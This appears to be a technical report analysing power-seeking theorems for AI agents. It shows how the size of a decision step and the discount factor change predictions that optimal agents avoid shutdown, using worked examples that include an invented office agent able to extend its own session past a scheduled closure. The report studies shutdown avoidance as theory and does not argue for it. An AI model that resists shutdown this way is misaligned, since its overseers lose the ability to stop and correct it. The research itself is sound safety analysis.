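# How the size of an AI agent's decision step affects predictions of power-seeking

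## Power-seeking theorems and the decision step

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about artificial agents that pursue their goals optimally. They identify environments in which, for most possible goals, it is optimal to avoid shutdown and keep many different futures within reach. The idea predates the theorems. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so intelligent agents of many kinds would probably pursue them. This claim is usually called instrumental convergence.

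The best-known power-seeking theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at NeurIPS in 2021). Most later theorems build on the same model, as the philosopher Thorstad notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which argues that the theorems cannot support fears of an AI catastrophe. The model describes an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, and it assumes that what counts as one decision is already settled. This hardly matters for a piece moving around a board, but one decision by a language model doing office work could be choosing a fragment of a word or planning a whole day. It is not obvious that a prediction made for one holds for the other.

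### Decisions, rewards and discounting

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. A decision step is a point at which the agent observes the current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on that state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state. In the version relevant here, rewards depend only on the state, so an agent in a state with reward 0.7 collects 0.7 at every step it spends there.

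The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward one step away keeps 99% of its weight and a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37%. At γ = 1, all rewards keep their full weight and their sum can grow without limit, so the theory instead compares policies by their long-run average reward per step. A policy that maximises this average is average-optimal. Rewards the agent collects on the way to where it ends up don't affect whether a policy is average-optimal, because any finite stretch of rewards adds nothing to an infinite average.

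The discount factor γ, often read as impatience, can also represent danger. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that faces a probability p of shutdown at every step unless it confronts the humans in charge, which ends the risk but carries a one-off penalty. The agent's chance of surviving a step is 1 − p, so its effective discount factor per step is γ(1 − p), or 0.9801 when γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01. Both γ and p are rates per step, so estimating either for a real system requires first knowing how long a step lasts.

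An MDP does not specify how long a decision step lasts. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter that introduces the model in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, allows steps to be "arbitrary successive stages of decision making and acting". Its examples of actions range from setting the voltages in a robot arm's motors to deciding whether to go to graduate school. In one example, a robot collects empty drink cans from an office, and searching for a can for a while is a single action, however many times the robot's wheels turn.

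### One office task, described four times

The same activity can be divided into steps of different sizes. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1998) give the example of a traveller who decides whether to visit a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, then whether to take a taxi. Calling the taxi breaks down further into dialling each digit and the muscle contractions that lift the receiver.

An agent built on a language model is much the same. In an invented example, a company asks its agent to move last year's expense claims into a new accounting system and send the finance team a summary. Partway through, the agent reads a notice that its session will close at noon unless someone extends it, which the agent has the access rights to do. The whole job takes 6,000 tokens of output and 40 tool calls.

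A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model produces text one token at a time. If each token is an action, the state is all the text so far and the job contains 6,000 decisions. To extend the session, the agent would have to write a run of perhaps thirty tokens that spell out the command. Because it could still write something else at each token, no single token is the decision to extend the session.

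A tool call is a message that makes another program do something, such as open a file or send an email. A turn is one complete tool call together with the environment's reply. Described in turns, the job contains 40 decisions, one of which is whether to extend the session. Most people who picture an agent resisting shutdown probably have something like this in mind.

One can also let the agent choose among subtasks: read the old claims, enter them, and write the summary. The agent then makes three decisions, or four if "keep the session open" is a separate subtask. If it is not, extending the session is part of "enter the claims", and the agent never chooses it separately. In reinforcement learning, an option is a subtask together with where it may start, how the agent acts during it, and when it ends. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) work out how a model built from options relates to the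 original MDP.

Finally, the agent may write a complete plan at the outset and then carry it out. The job is a single decision among whole plans, some of which include extending the session. In all four cases the same files change in the same order, but the number of decisions between the notice and noon differs.

### POWER and "most reward functions"

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it for each state. Take a collection of possible reward functions. For each one, work out the best total of discounted reward that the agent could obtain starting from the state; then average over the collection. Two corrections follow. The agent has no control over the reward of the state it already occupies, so the measure leaves that reward out. And because the totals blow up as γ approaches 1, a factor in front scales them back. In symbols, with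 R for a reward function and V for the best total from state s:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

Suppose every state draws its reward independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. An inescapable shutdown state then has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbour and stay there has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Neither value depends on the discount factor γ, but POWER generally does. For example, if the agent can stay in a state for ever or visit a neighbour that it must leave immediately, the paper gives the state a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 when γ is close to 0 and falls to 7/12 at γ = 1, because the agent can choose the better of the two states for the next step but can be in the neighbour only every other step in the long run. The definition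 of POWER therefore already depends on the timing of moves, measured in steps.

These figures depend on the collection of reward functions. A collection that puts all its weight on rewarding shutdown gives the shutdown state the most POWER of all. To say something that does not hang on one collection, Turner and colleagues count permutations. Fix any reward function and list every way of handing out the same rewards to different states. One action beats another for "most reward functions" if, in every such list, the permutations that strictly favour the first are at least as numerous as those that strictly favour the second. The authors compare this to a vote that one side can tie but never lose. (They apply the same count to probability distributions over reward functions, and a single reward function is the special case.)

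*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with a simplified Pac-Man game. The player can die at once to a ghost, or survive and finish with either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. An agent that picks the highest-valued ending survives under four of the assignments and dies under two, a two-to-one margin for survival. The paper proves a general version, in which n suitable ways of redirecting the agent away from an ending guarantee a margin of at least n to one. The proof doesn't assume optimal choice, but it does require that changing the agent's parameters can redirect its decisions. Many decision procedures meet this requirement, but an agent that always does the same thing, for example, does not.

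Actions that lead to states with more POWER are usually optimal for more reward functions, but not always. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet with uniform random rewards the first action is optimal only a third of the time.

Critics object most to the equal weight on each permutation. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives another permutation with equal weight, but hardly anyone thinks he could just as easily have grown up with the swapped values. He argues that the same is true of an AI system that learns its values in a reasonable if imperfect training environment. Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to specify good reward functions and that some permutations are likelier than others. Their claim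 is about what to expect of an arbitrary reward function without such information. The equal weighting therefore seems best read as a presumption that knowledge about training can overturn. Below, "probability" refers to rewards drawn at random, not to any developer's actual choices.

### Which results hold at every discount factor

The results fall into two groups with different conditions on γ, and the group that covers shutdown has the stricter condition.

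Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 hold for every discount factor γ from 0 to 1. They require that the futures available after one action contain an exact copy, under some relabelling of states, of the futures available after the other. The timing must also match, so a future in which the agent reaches a resting place after two steps is not a copy of one in which it arrives after one. In the paper's main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room has an entrance and two further states. The agent can remain in either of those two states in the right-hand room, but in only one of them in the left-hand room. The right-hand room contains a step-for-step copy of the left-hand one, so going right is better than going left for most reward functions at every γ. Turner and colleagues call this kind of symmetry hard to satisfy.

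Shutdown does not fit the pattern. An agent that shuts down immediately reaches the state where it will stay, while an agent that enters a room must first pass through an entrance where it cannot stay, so no future in either room matches shutdown. In his retelling of the theory, Thorstad ranks both rooms above shutdown for any discount factor, which is more than the original proves. He says in a footnote that the original passage about shutdown relies on a result without discounting and that he has simplified it.

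That result is Corollary 6.14, which holds only at γ = 1. An outcome here is a final state, or a cycle of states, in which the agent can remain. Suppose the agent can reach at least two different single states in which it can remain. For any one of them, it is average-optimal to end up in some other outcome for most reward functions in the sense above. If the agent can reach a third such state, it is not also true that ending up in the chosen state is average-optimal for most reward functions.

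The corollary concerns where the agent ends. A robot may pass through the middle of a room, and even pause there, without ending there. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so one that ends elsewhere never entered it. Turner and colleagues use this fact to get from the corollary to the claim that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. In their full Pac-Man example, going left leads to immediate death and one final screen, while other directions keep thousands of outcomes reachable.

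The results are less settled for γ just below 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. The paper does not state how close γ must be, and it leaves the corresponding result for the probability of being optimal to future work. It explicitly conjectures that agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at others' expense.

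The theorems cover optimal policies in models with finitely many states and actions, where the agent observes the full state. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained agents are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to hold in those cases too.

### A shutdown choice with numbers in it

Real agents, to the extent the model fits them at all, discount at least a little, so it helps to have a case where the probability can be calculated for any γ. The calculation below is original to this report but uses the definitions of Turner and colleagues.

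An agent chooses whether to accept or avoid shutdown. If it accepts, it enters the shutdown state at the next step and stays there. If it avoids shutdown, it can reach any one of k other final states, Δ steps later than it would have reached shutdown. Each final state, including shutdown, has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. All other states have zero reward. The agent knows the rewards and chooses optimally.

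Write U for the reward of the shutdown state and M for the largest of the other k rewards. A reward of r at every step for ever is worth r/(1 − γ) at the moment it begins. Shutdown begins one step from now, so it is worth γU/(1 − γ). The best alternative begins Δ steps after that and is worth γ^(1+Δ) · M/(1 − γ). The common factors cancel, and avoiding shutdown is better exactly when

γ^Δ · M > U.

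Now hold M fixed. The left-hand side is some number between 0 and 1, and a uniform draw U falls below a number between 0 and 1 with probability equal to that number. The chance that avoidance is optimal is thus γ^Δ · M for a given M, and what remains is to average over M. The largest of k uniform draws averages k/(k + 1). So

probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal = γ^Δ · k/(k + 1).

With three alternatives, one step of delay and γ = 0.99, this gives 0.99 × 0.75 = 0.7425.

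At γ = 1 the first factor disappears and the answer is k/(k + 1), or 0.75 for three alternatives. The four final states have independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest. Counting permutations would give the same three-to-one margin. The delay is irrelevant in this case because the criterion is average-optimality.

When γ < 1, the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal cannot exceed γ^Δ, however many alternatives there are. Avoiding shutdown is more likely to be optimal than shutting down only while γ^Δ is greater than (k + 1)/(2k), where k is the number of alternatives. For k = 3, this threshold is two thirds. With a single alternative, the two options are equally likely to be optimal at γ = 1, and any discounting makes shutdown the more likely optimum because its reward comes sooner.

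In the same example with Δ = 1, avoiding shutdown takes the agent to a state from which it can pick any of the three alternatives at the next step. That state has POWER 3/4 at every γ, compared with 1/2 for the shutdown state. By this measure, avoiding shutdown always seeks power, even though at γ = 0.6 it would be optimal only 45% of the time.

The example makes two simplifications. The first is that the intermediate state gives no reward, which penalises delay as much as possible when rewards are never negative. If that state also drew a uniform reward, the figure of 0.7425 would rise to 0.7475. The second simplification, the number of outcomes, matters much more. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, which he calls Dreamland. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions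 favour going there. In the example at γ = 1, three alternatives set against nine shutdown-like states would make avoidance optimal only a quarter of the time. Thorstad argues that either this is an absurdly easy safety measure, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much alike and value them alike, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

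This doesn't invalidate the theorems, since they are statements about a given model. It weakens the inference from the model to a prediction about an actual agent, because k depends on how finely the modeller divides up the ways things can end. Δ also depends on the modeller's choices, in this case how finely they divide up time, and this has received less attention. Turner (2022) writes in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that the vast majority of objective functions will score "plans which avoid shutdown" more highly. The theorem he relies on is about policies that choose an action at each step of an MDP, and a plan might be a thousand such steps or just one.

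If the decisions of the agent with the expense claims are tool calls, extending the session might add one step before it reaches the outcomes beyond noon, and 0.7425 is a fair illustration. If its decisions are tokens, the same command takes thirty steps, and someone would have to decide whether γ is still 0.99. Nothing in the MDP settles this, and people disagree about who is entitled to settle it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes a version of the problem as an exercise about driving, where the actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, or choices of destination. The exercise asks whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one level or whether it is a free choice. The same question arises when choosing what counts as one step for an agent that might avoid shutdown.

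## The same shutdown choice with shorter steps

Suppose someone describes the shutdown example at a finer scale by cutting every step into 100. Each old step becomes a chain of 100 short ones, and the states along the chain give no reward and lead nowhere new. The agent still compares shutdown with three alternatives that it would reach later, but the delay is now 100 steps instead of one. The formula from the previous section still applies, and its result depends on which discount factor γ goes into it. (The calculations for this example, here and below, are again original to this report.)

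If γ stays at 0.99 per step, 100 steps of delay shrink a reward's weight to 0.99^100, or about 37%. The probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal falls from 0.7425 to about 0.27, so shutdown is now optimal for most reward functions. To keep the agent's preferences the same, γ must make 100 short steps discount as much as one old step did. Setting γ to 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.9999, does this and returns the probability to exactly 0.7425. At γ = 1 the probability is 0.75 for any step length.

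| Short steps per old step | Probability with γ left at 0.99 | Converted γ | Probability with converted γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7425 | 0.99 | 0.7425 |
| 10 | 0.678 | 0.9990 | 0.7425 |
| 30 | 0.555 | 0.99967 | 0.7425 |
| 41 | 0.497 | 0.99975 | 0.7425 |
| 100 | 0.275 | 0.99990 | 0.7425 |

Letting the agent pause or turn back halfway along a chain would make no difference. The agent knows all the rewards from the start and the states in between give no reward, so an optimal agent would never do either.

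The fall to 0.27 therefore comes mainly from a change in how much the agent discounts delay, not from the finer description. An agent with γ = 0.99 per short step would accept a 63% smaller reward to avoid waiting one old step, while the original agent would accept only a 1% smaller one. The two agents look alike only because "γ = 0.99" doesn't specify the length of the step.

POWER changes in the same way. In the original example, avoiding shutdown leads to more POWER (3/4 against 1/2) at every γ. With shorter steps, the agent's first step commits it to a chain ending either in shutdown or at the junction with the alternatives. If γ stays at 0.99, the first state on the way to shutdown has POWER of about 0.19 and the first state on the other chain only about 0.10, so accepting shutdown becomes the power-seeking action. If γ is converted, the figures are about 0.50 and 0.74. The agent reaches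 shutdown sooner than the alternatives, but this did not affect the comparison in the original example because POWER ignores the current state's reward.

The results that hold at every γ depend less on step size. In the example with two rooms, cutting every step into the same number of pieces stretches both rooms by the same factor. The larger room still contains a copy of the smaller one, so it is still the better choice for most reward functions, with or without conversion. The proposition does not apply if the steps are cut unevenly. For example, if each token is a step and the command for one door is longer than the command for the other, the timing no longer matches.

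### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The weights 1, γ, γ², and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. This sum is a rough horizon, in steps, and rewards much further away than that have little influence on what is optimal. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) point out in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that if γ stays fixed while steps shrink, the horizon stays the same in steps but goes to zero in physical time, so the agent becomes increasingly short-sighted. They replace γ with γ^δt, where δt is the length of a step in some fixed unit, which keeps the horizon roughly constant in physical time. They also multiply each reward by δt so that shorter steps don't mean more reward per second.

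In the shutdown example, the horizon is 100 old steps. After the steps are shortened, without conversion, the horizon is 100 short steps, which equal one old step. The alternatives are then one full horizon further away than shutdown.

The majority flips well before that. With three alternatives and γ = 0.99, avoiding shutdown is optimal for just over half of the reward functions at a delay of 40 steps, and for just under half at 41. For k alternatives the flip comes at a delay of

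Δ = ln(2k/(k + 1)) / ln(1/γ).

For γ close to 1 and k = 3, the flip occurs at a delay of about 0.4 of the horizon. Adding alternatives increases this delay, but never beyond about 0.69 of the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 69 steps makes shutdown the more likely optimum even with a million alternatives.

For the office agent, the length of a command can therefore decide the prediction. If extending the session takes thirty tokens and γ is 0.99 per token, the probability is 0.55. If the command also had to include a long file path, it could easily exceed 41 tokens, and the prediction would reverse. Nothing important about an agent's attitude to shutdown is likely to depend on the length of a file path, which seems a good reason to distrust any prediction that keeps γ fixed across descriptions.

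When steps are short, an agent with a γ close to 1 may still discount rewards heavily over a few seconds. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds. A discount factor of 0.98 per reading amounts to about 0.5 per second, so a reward one second away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

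### What one short step can gain

If γ is converted to match the step length, the choice between shutdown and its alternatives stays the same. But an agent may also gain power gradually, by moving towards a place with more possibilities, and then the amount it can gain in a single step matters.

Turner and colleagues prove a bound in their Proposition 5.5. Suppose all rewards lie between b and c, and two states s and s′ can each reach the other in one step with certainty. Then their POWER differs by at most

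(c − b)(1 − γ).

An agent in s can move to s′ and then do whatever is best there, so V(s) is at least R(s) + γV(s′). By the definition of POWER, POWER(s) is therefore at least (1 − γ) times the average of V(s′). V(s′) is at most R(s′) + γc/(1 − γ), because the agent collects at most c per step after the first. Together, these bounds imply that POWER(s′) exceeds POWER(s) by at most (1 − γ) times the average of c − R(s′), which is no more than (c − b)(1 − γ). Swapping s and s′ in the argument gives the same limit on how much POWER(s) can exceed POWER(s′).

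With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a reversible step can change POWER by at most 0.01. If we divide the step into 100 shorter ones and convert γ to match, each can change POWER by at most about 0.0001. Together, the 100 short steps can still change it by about 0.01, the same as one original step.

Shorter steps can reduce the POWER gained per step without reducing the total gain. In a made-up example, a corridor takes 50 steps to walk and gives no reward. The agent can turn round anywhere, and at the far end it can enter any of three final states with uniformly random rewards. At γ = 0.99, POWER is about 0.45 at the near end and 0.75 at the far end, an average gain of 0.006 per step. If the walk takes 5,000 short steps and γ is converted, POWER at each end is the same, but the average gain per step falls to about 0.00006. Without conversion, POWER at the near end is practically zero,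 and nearly all of the gain comes in the last few hundred steps.

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions, and any positive difference counts. An optimal agent will therefore walk down the corridor however small the gain per step. With shorter steps, the agent loses less by taking a single step the wrong way.

When γ is close to 1, the bound limits how much POWER an irreversible step can gain, but not how much it can lose. The argument that POWER(s′) cannot be much higher than POWER(s) needs only the move from s to s′, so it applies to any step with a certain outcome, reversible or not. In the original shutdown example at γ = 1, the agent starts with POWER 0.8. Accepting shutdown lowers it to 0.5, and avoiding shutdown lowers it to 0.75 because the agent gives up the chance of shutting down. An agent that avoids shutdown is mostly keeping the POWER it has, though the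 term "power-seeking" can suggest that it is gaining more. The loss of 0.3 from accepting stays about the same however short the step is, as long as γ is converted to the new step length or equals 1.

Turner and colleagues expect situations like this to be reasonably common. In one of their examples, a robot is in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would permanently remove some of the futures the robot could reach, so optimal policies tend not to do it.

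Finer steps also make it clearer where the point of no return is. Suppose the office agent reads at ten o'clock that its session will close at noon. Doing nothing for the next second loses it almost nothing, because it can extend the session a second later. It incurs the whole loss only if it fails to act at the last moment when it still can. If the agent instead chooses among a few long subtasks, its decision at ten may already determine whether it incurs that loss. An observer who sees an optimal agent with one-second steps leave the session alone all morning therefore learns very little about what it will do at 11:59.

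### Learning when actions look alike

An optimal agent acts correctly on a difference of 0.00006. An agent that has to learn from experience may not notice it.

Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate an action value, the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts well afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. Tallec and colleagues prove that, when states and rewards change smoothly over time, the differences between the values of the actions in a state shrink in proportion to the length of the step. This happens even with γ converted, because an action that lasts a hundredth of a second barely changes the future. In the limit of continuous time, the action value doesn't depend on the action at all. Once the network's errors are larger than the differences between action values, its ranking of actions is mostly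 noise.

Their remedy builds on a proposal Leemon Baird made in 1994. The agent learns the state's value separately from each action's advantage, which is the action's value minus the state's value, divided by the step length. The division keeps the advantage at a usable size as steps shrink.

Tallec and colleagues compared their method, Deep Advantage Updating, with a standard one, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, on five simulated control tasks at several step lengths, averaging over five runs. They converted γ for the standard method too, so its failures cannot be due to short-sightedness. With shorter steps, the standard method got worse on Ant and Half-Cheetah and more erratic on Pendulum. The new method performed reasonably at all step lengths on Pendulum, Ant and Bipedal Walker, but was not clearly stable on Half-Cheetah. The Cartpole results were too noisy to interpret.

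Shorter steps also hinder exploration. Many agents explore by occasionally taking a random action. Tallec and colleagues prove that, as steps shrink, these random actions average out and the agent follows a predictable path. Such an agent might never stray far enough from that path to discover what is at the end of a corridor.

None of the five tasks contains a choice like shutdown, so the implications for power-seeking are conjecture. A learner with very short steps would probably have the most trouble with slow, reversible accumulation, where each step is worth almost nothing, and the least trouble with irreversible losses. Tallec and colleagues describe something similar in the pendulum task. Depending on its position and speed, the pendulum can either reach the top directly or must swing back first. At the boundary between these cases, a single action matters however brief it is, so their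 smoothness assumption fails and the action values do not converge.

*Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) extends the finding to agents that learn the whole probability distribution of future reward instead of its average. As steps get shorter, the distributions for different actions also converge, but more slowly. Making steps 100 times shorter shrinks differences in the average about a hundredfold, but may shrink the distance between distributions only tenfold. In a simulated trading task, a version of the advantage for whole distributions gave better results at high decision frequencies. Methods that adjust the policy directly can also have trouble with short steps. De Asis and Sutton cite a 2006 result by Rémi Munos that the variance of these methods' learning signal can become infinite as step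 length approaches zero.

Shorter steps do have advantages. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compares the same kinds of controllers deciding every 32 milliseconds and every 128 milliseconds. The paper's own method kept most of its performance at the slower rate, but the others lost more. Frequent decisions limit the damage that one bad action can do, but they make it harder to work out which of many decisions led to a good result. How shorter steps affect the reward lost during learning is still a research question. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) points out that if a bound on this loss grows with the number of steps, dividing a task of fixed duration more finely can make the bound arbitrarily large. The paper looks for conditions under which this does not happen.

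An agent can also make fewer decisions without any change to the problem. *TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) lets an agent choose both an action and how many steps to hold it. The method discounts by the number of steps the action is held, so the optimal policy and the action values stay the same. On a small grid with a cliff, the agent averaged about 5 decisions per attempt, compared with 28 for ordinary Q-learning, and learned to reach the goal reliably about 12 times faster. In a model like this, the probability would stay at 0.7425 even though the agent makes far fewer decisions.

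### Where γ comes from

Converting γ takes one line of arithmetic, and Tallec and colleagues note that designers usually know the length of a step, because a camera's frame rate or a simulator's clock sets it. A designer may still leave γ unchanged, since many treat it as one more setting to tune, and a value that worked before is a natural place to start. Designers may also want the short horizon. If credit is harder to assign over many decisions, a γ of 0.99 limits the problem to roughly the next hundred decisions, however little time they cover.

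Unequal step lengths add a further problem. No single converted γ fits both a tool call that returns in a fraction of a second and one that takes an hour, so the designer has to record the time that passes. De Asis and Sutton show that even this leaves a small mismatch, because the usual formula gives the first reward full weight although it arrives only at the end of the first step. When steps are equal, this multiplies every total by the same constant and changes no decision, but it can matter when they are unequal. In a simulated robot task with irregular intervals, discounting the first reward as well never did worse than the usual formula after both were tuned, and sometimes did much better.

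All of this assumes that there is a correct discount rate per unit of time to preserve. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that many researchers favour stating the problem in continuous time and choosing a step only when they implement it. γ per step is then calculated from the rate. This is natural for a robot arm, which keeps moving between the controller's decisions, but less obviously right for a language model, because little happens between one token and the next.

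A continuous-time model still needs a discount rate, and the arguments for any particular number are weak. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that researchers adopted a constant γ mainly for practical reasons, and that nobody has shown it to suit general use. He imagines an agent that walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff. The low path is worth 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50, and the agent can jump down a level but never climb back. He also assigns plausible values to some routes that switch paths. No model with one state per path and a constant γ below 1 reproduces all these values. With γ = 0.9, the high path has a value of −30 and the middle one −20, which reverses their order.

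Pitis then derives a discount from seven axioms of rational choice. This discount can depend on the state and the action, and can exceed 1 for a while as long as the agent discounts in the long run. His result is less of a problem for the power-seeking theorems than the cliff example suggests, because the theorems concern best policies, and a model with a constant γ can still match the true value of the best policy. But the axioms do not imply a particular discount, such as 0.99.

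A known risk of shutdown acts like extra discounting and is the strongest reason to choose a particular γ. If an agent has a 1% chance per hour of being switched off for unrelated reasons, a model with one-minute steps has to use the equivalent chance per minute, because shorter steps don't change the hourly risk. The risk might instead come with each decision, for example if a human reviewer checks one in every hundred tool calls and sometimes ends the session. It then depends on the number of calls, regardless of how long they take. Splitting each call into tokens adds no reviews, so the right γ per token has to be converted from the rate per call.

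## A chatbot modelled one token at a time

In the shutdown example, shorter steps with a converted γ changed nothing because the agent could still reach the same final states. Modelling a chatbot token by token usually changes the final states too. Each state is then a piece of text instead of a situation in an office or a game.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers train language models by reinforcement learning, sets out the standard model. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the text. The process stops when the model produces an end token to mark the response as complete, or when the text reaches a maximum length. The reward usually comes only at that point, for example for a correct final answer. Nearly all training software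 sets the discount factor γ to 1, which is safe because every response has a finite length. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes the same model and adds that the end token leads to an absorbing state, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave.

The power-seeking theorems need a small adjustment to fit this model. If every response led to the same absorbing state, there would be no different outcomes to compare. The calculations below, which are again original to this report, therefore give each finished text its own final state, where the agent collects that text's reward at every step from then on. At γ = 1, this ranks the texts exactly as a single reward at the end would.

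In the token model, two texts that differ in one token stay different whatever the model appends to them, whereas an agent in a game can often reach the same square by two routes. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) points out that each state therefore contains the complete history of the agent's actions, unlike the states of an ordinary MDP. The states form a tree, which *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) defines as a structure where every state except the first has exactly one parent, so exactly one path leads to each end state.

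### Two small trees

Suppose a language has two tokens, A and B, and every text is three tokens long. Four of the eight possible texts begin with A and four with B. If each text's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the best text is equally likely to begin with either token. This holds at every γ, because swapping A and B throughout turns one half of the tree into the other without changing when rewards arrive.

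At every step, the agent also has the same POWER whether it writes A or B. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, POWER is 8/9 before the agent has written anything, 4/5 after one token, 2/3 after two and 1/2 once the text is finished. Each token lowers POWER because it rules out half of the remaining texts.

Now suppose the agent can also choose an end token at any point, and must end once the text is three tokens long. There is one empty text, two texts of length one, four of length two and eight of length three, which makes 15. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Ending at once is optimal only if the empty text is the best, so writing something first is optimal with probability 14/15. This is an instance of Corollary 6.14 of Turner and colleagues, since the agent can reach many different final states. The tendency to keep writing weakens as the text grows.

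| Tokens written so far | Texts still reachable | Chance that ending now is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1/15 |
| 1 | 7 | 1/7 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The Llama-3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to Yang and colleagues. With that vocabulary and a maximum length of ten tokens, there are about 10^51 possible texts, one of which is empty. All but about one in 128,000 of these texts are ten tokens long, so an optimal agent with a randomly drawn goal would nearly always write until it reached the limit.

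Some developers apply a discount per token in training. In the 15-text tree, a discount of γ = 0.99 lowers the share of goals that favour continuing only from 93% to 91%. In the tree with 128,000 tokens, the same discount changes the prediction from the longest possible answer to almost the shortest, with the optimal text a single token long about 99% of the time and empty otherwise. Among 128,000 one-token texts, at least one almost certainly has a reward above 0.999, and no longer text can make up for the 1% lost to discounting with a second token. This result depends on rewards having a maximum, as they do when drawn from a uniform distribution.

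### Is continuing to write a kind of power?

An agent that hasn't ended its text has more POWER than one that has. In the 15-text tree, an agent that has written one token and is still writing has a POWER of 7/8, compared with 1/2 for an agent that has finished its text.

In the ordinary sense, though, power has something to do with resources or getting one's way when others would prefer something else. This model has no resources and nobody with competing preferences. The end token is also a poor stand-in for shutdown, because the agent chooses it as a way of finishing. The tendency looks more like long-windedness than power-seeking. Someone halfway through a letter has more possible letters ahead of them than someone who has just signed one, but few people would call the first writer more powerful.

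It isn't a good prediction of long-windedness either. Yang and colleagues describe several methods developers use to control response length during training. One gives zero reward to any response over a length cutoff and lowers the cutoff as training goes on. The length of a trained model's answers depends heavily on rewards like these, which developers choose deliberately rather than draw at random.

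The example becomes more like shutdown if texts are again exactly three tokens long, but a customer closes the chat if the first token is B. Only one finished text then begins with B, while four begin with A, so A is the better first token for four out of five equally likely goals. The agent avoids B because the customer's reaction would take away its remaining choices. The tendency arises because the chat can be cut short. Shrinking the step to a token contributes nothing, since the eight-text tree has steps of the same size and no such tendency.

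### When different texts have the same effect

People mostly care about what a text does, and many texts do the same thing. For example, an agent can usually write the command that extends its session in several ways. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) represents the world as a finite set of states, with each token moving the world from one state to another, and uses S(q) for the set of all token sequences that lead to state q.

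Suppose the office agent's first three tokens are each A or B, and that AAA is the command that extends its session. After AAA, the session stays open and the agent can choose any one of three results. The other seven sequences do nothing, and the session closes. The agent can therefore produce ten finished texts but reach only four final states of the world, because the seven texts that end with the session closed all lead to the same state.

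Extending the session is optimal 30% of the time if goals are random rewards on texts, and 75% of the time if they are random rewards on states of the world. Both calculations use the same tokens and timing, with γ = 1, and differ only in whether rewards are assigned to texts or to states.

Counting texts can also overstate the number of distinct outcomes. If nobody reads any of the 15 texts in the earlier tree and they have no other effect, all of them lead to the same state of the world. An agent whose goal concerns only the world is then indifferent about when to end, so the 14-to-1 majority for continuing disappears.

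A goal about the world is also a goal about texts, one that gives equal rewards to all texts with the same effect. Few goals about texts do this. Swapping the rewards of two randomly chosen texts usually breaks the pattern, producing a goal that rewards one spelling of a command more than another even though both have the same effect. The two calculations give different results because the permutation count gives each of these scrambled goals the same weight as the original.

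The number of texts still matters for some agents whose goals concern only the world. Developers often add an entropy bonus in training, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) reports an earlier finding that, where paths merge, an agent that maximises reward plus entropy reaches an end state with a probability that grows with both its reward and the number of paths to it. In the session example, if all four states of the world were equally good, such an agent would let the session close 70% of the time, because seven of the ten texts lead there. Extending would become more likely than closing only if each of the three extended outcomes were better than the closed session by more than about 0.85 times the weight on the entropy bonus.

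### Turner and ofer on the sales chatbot

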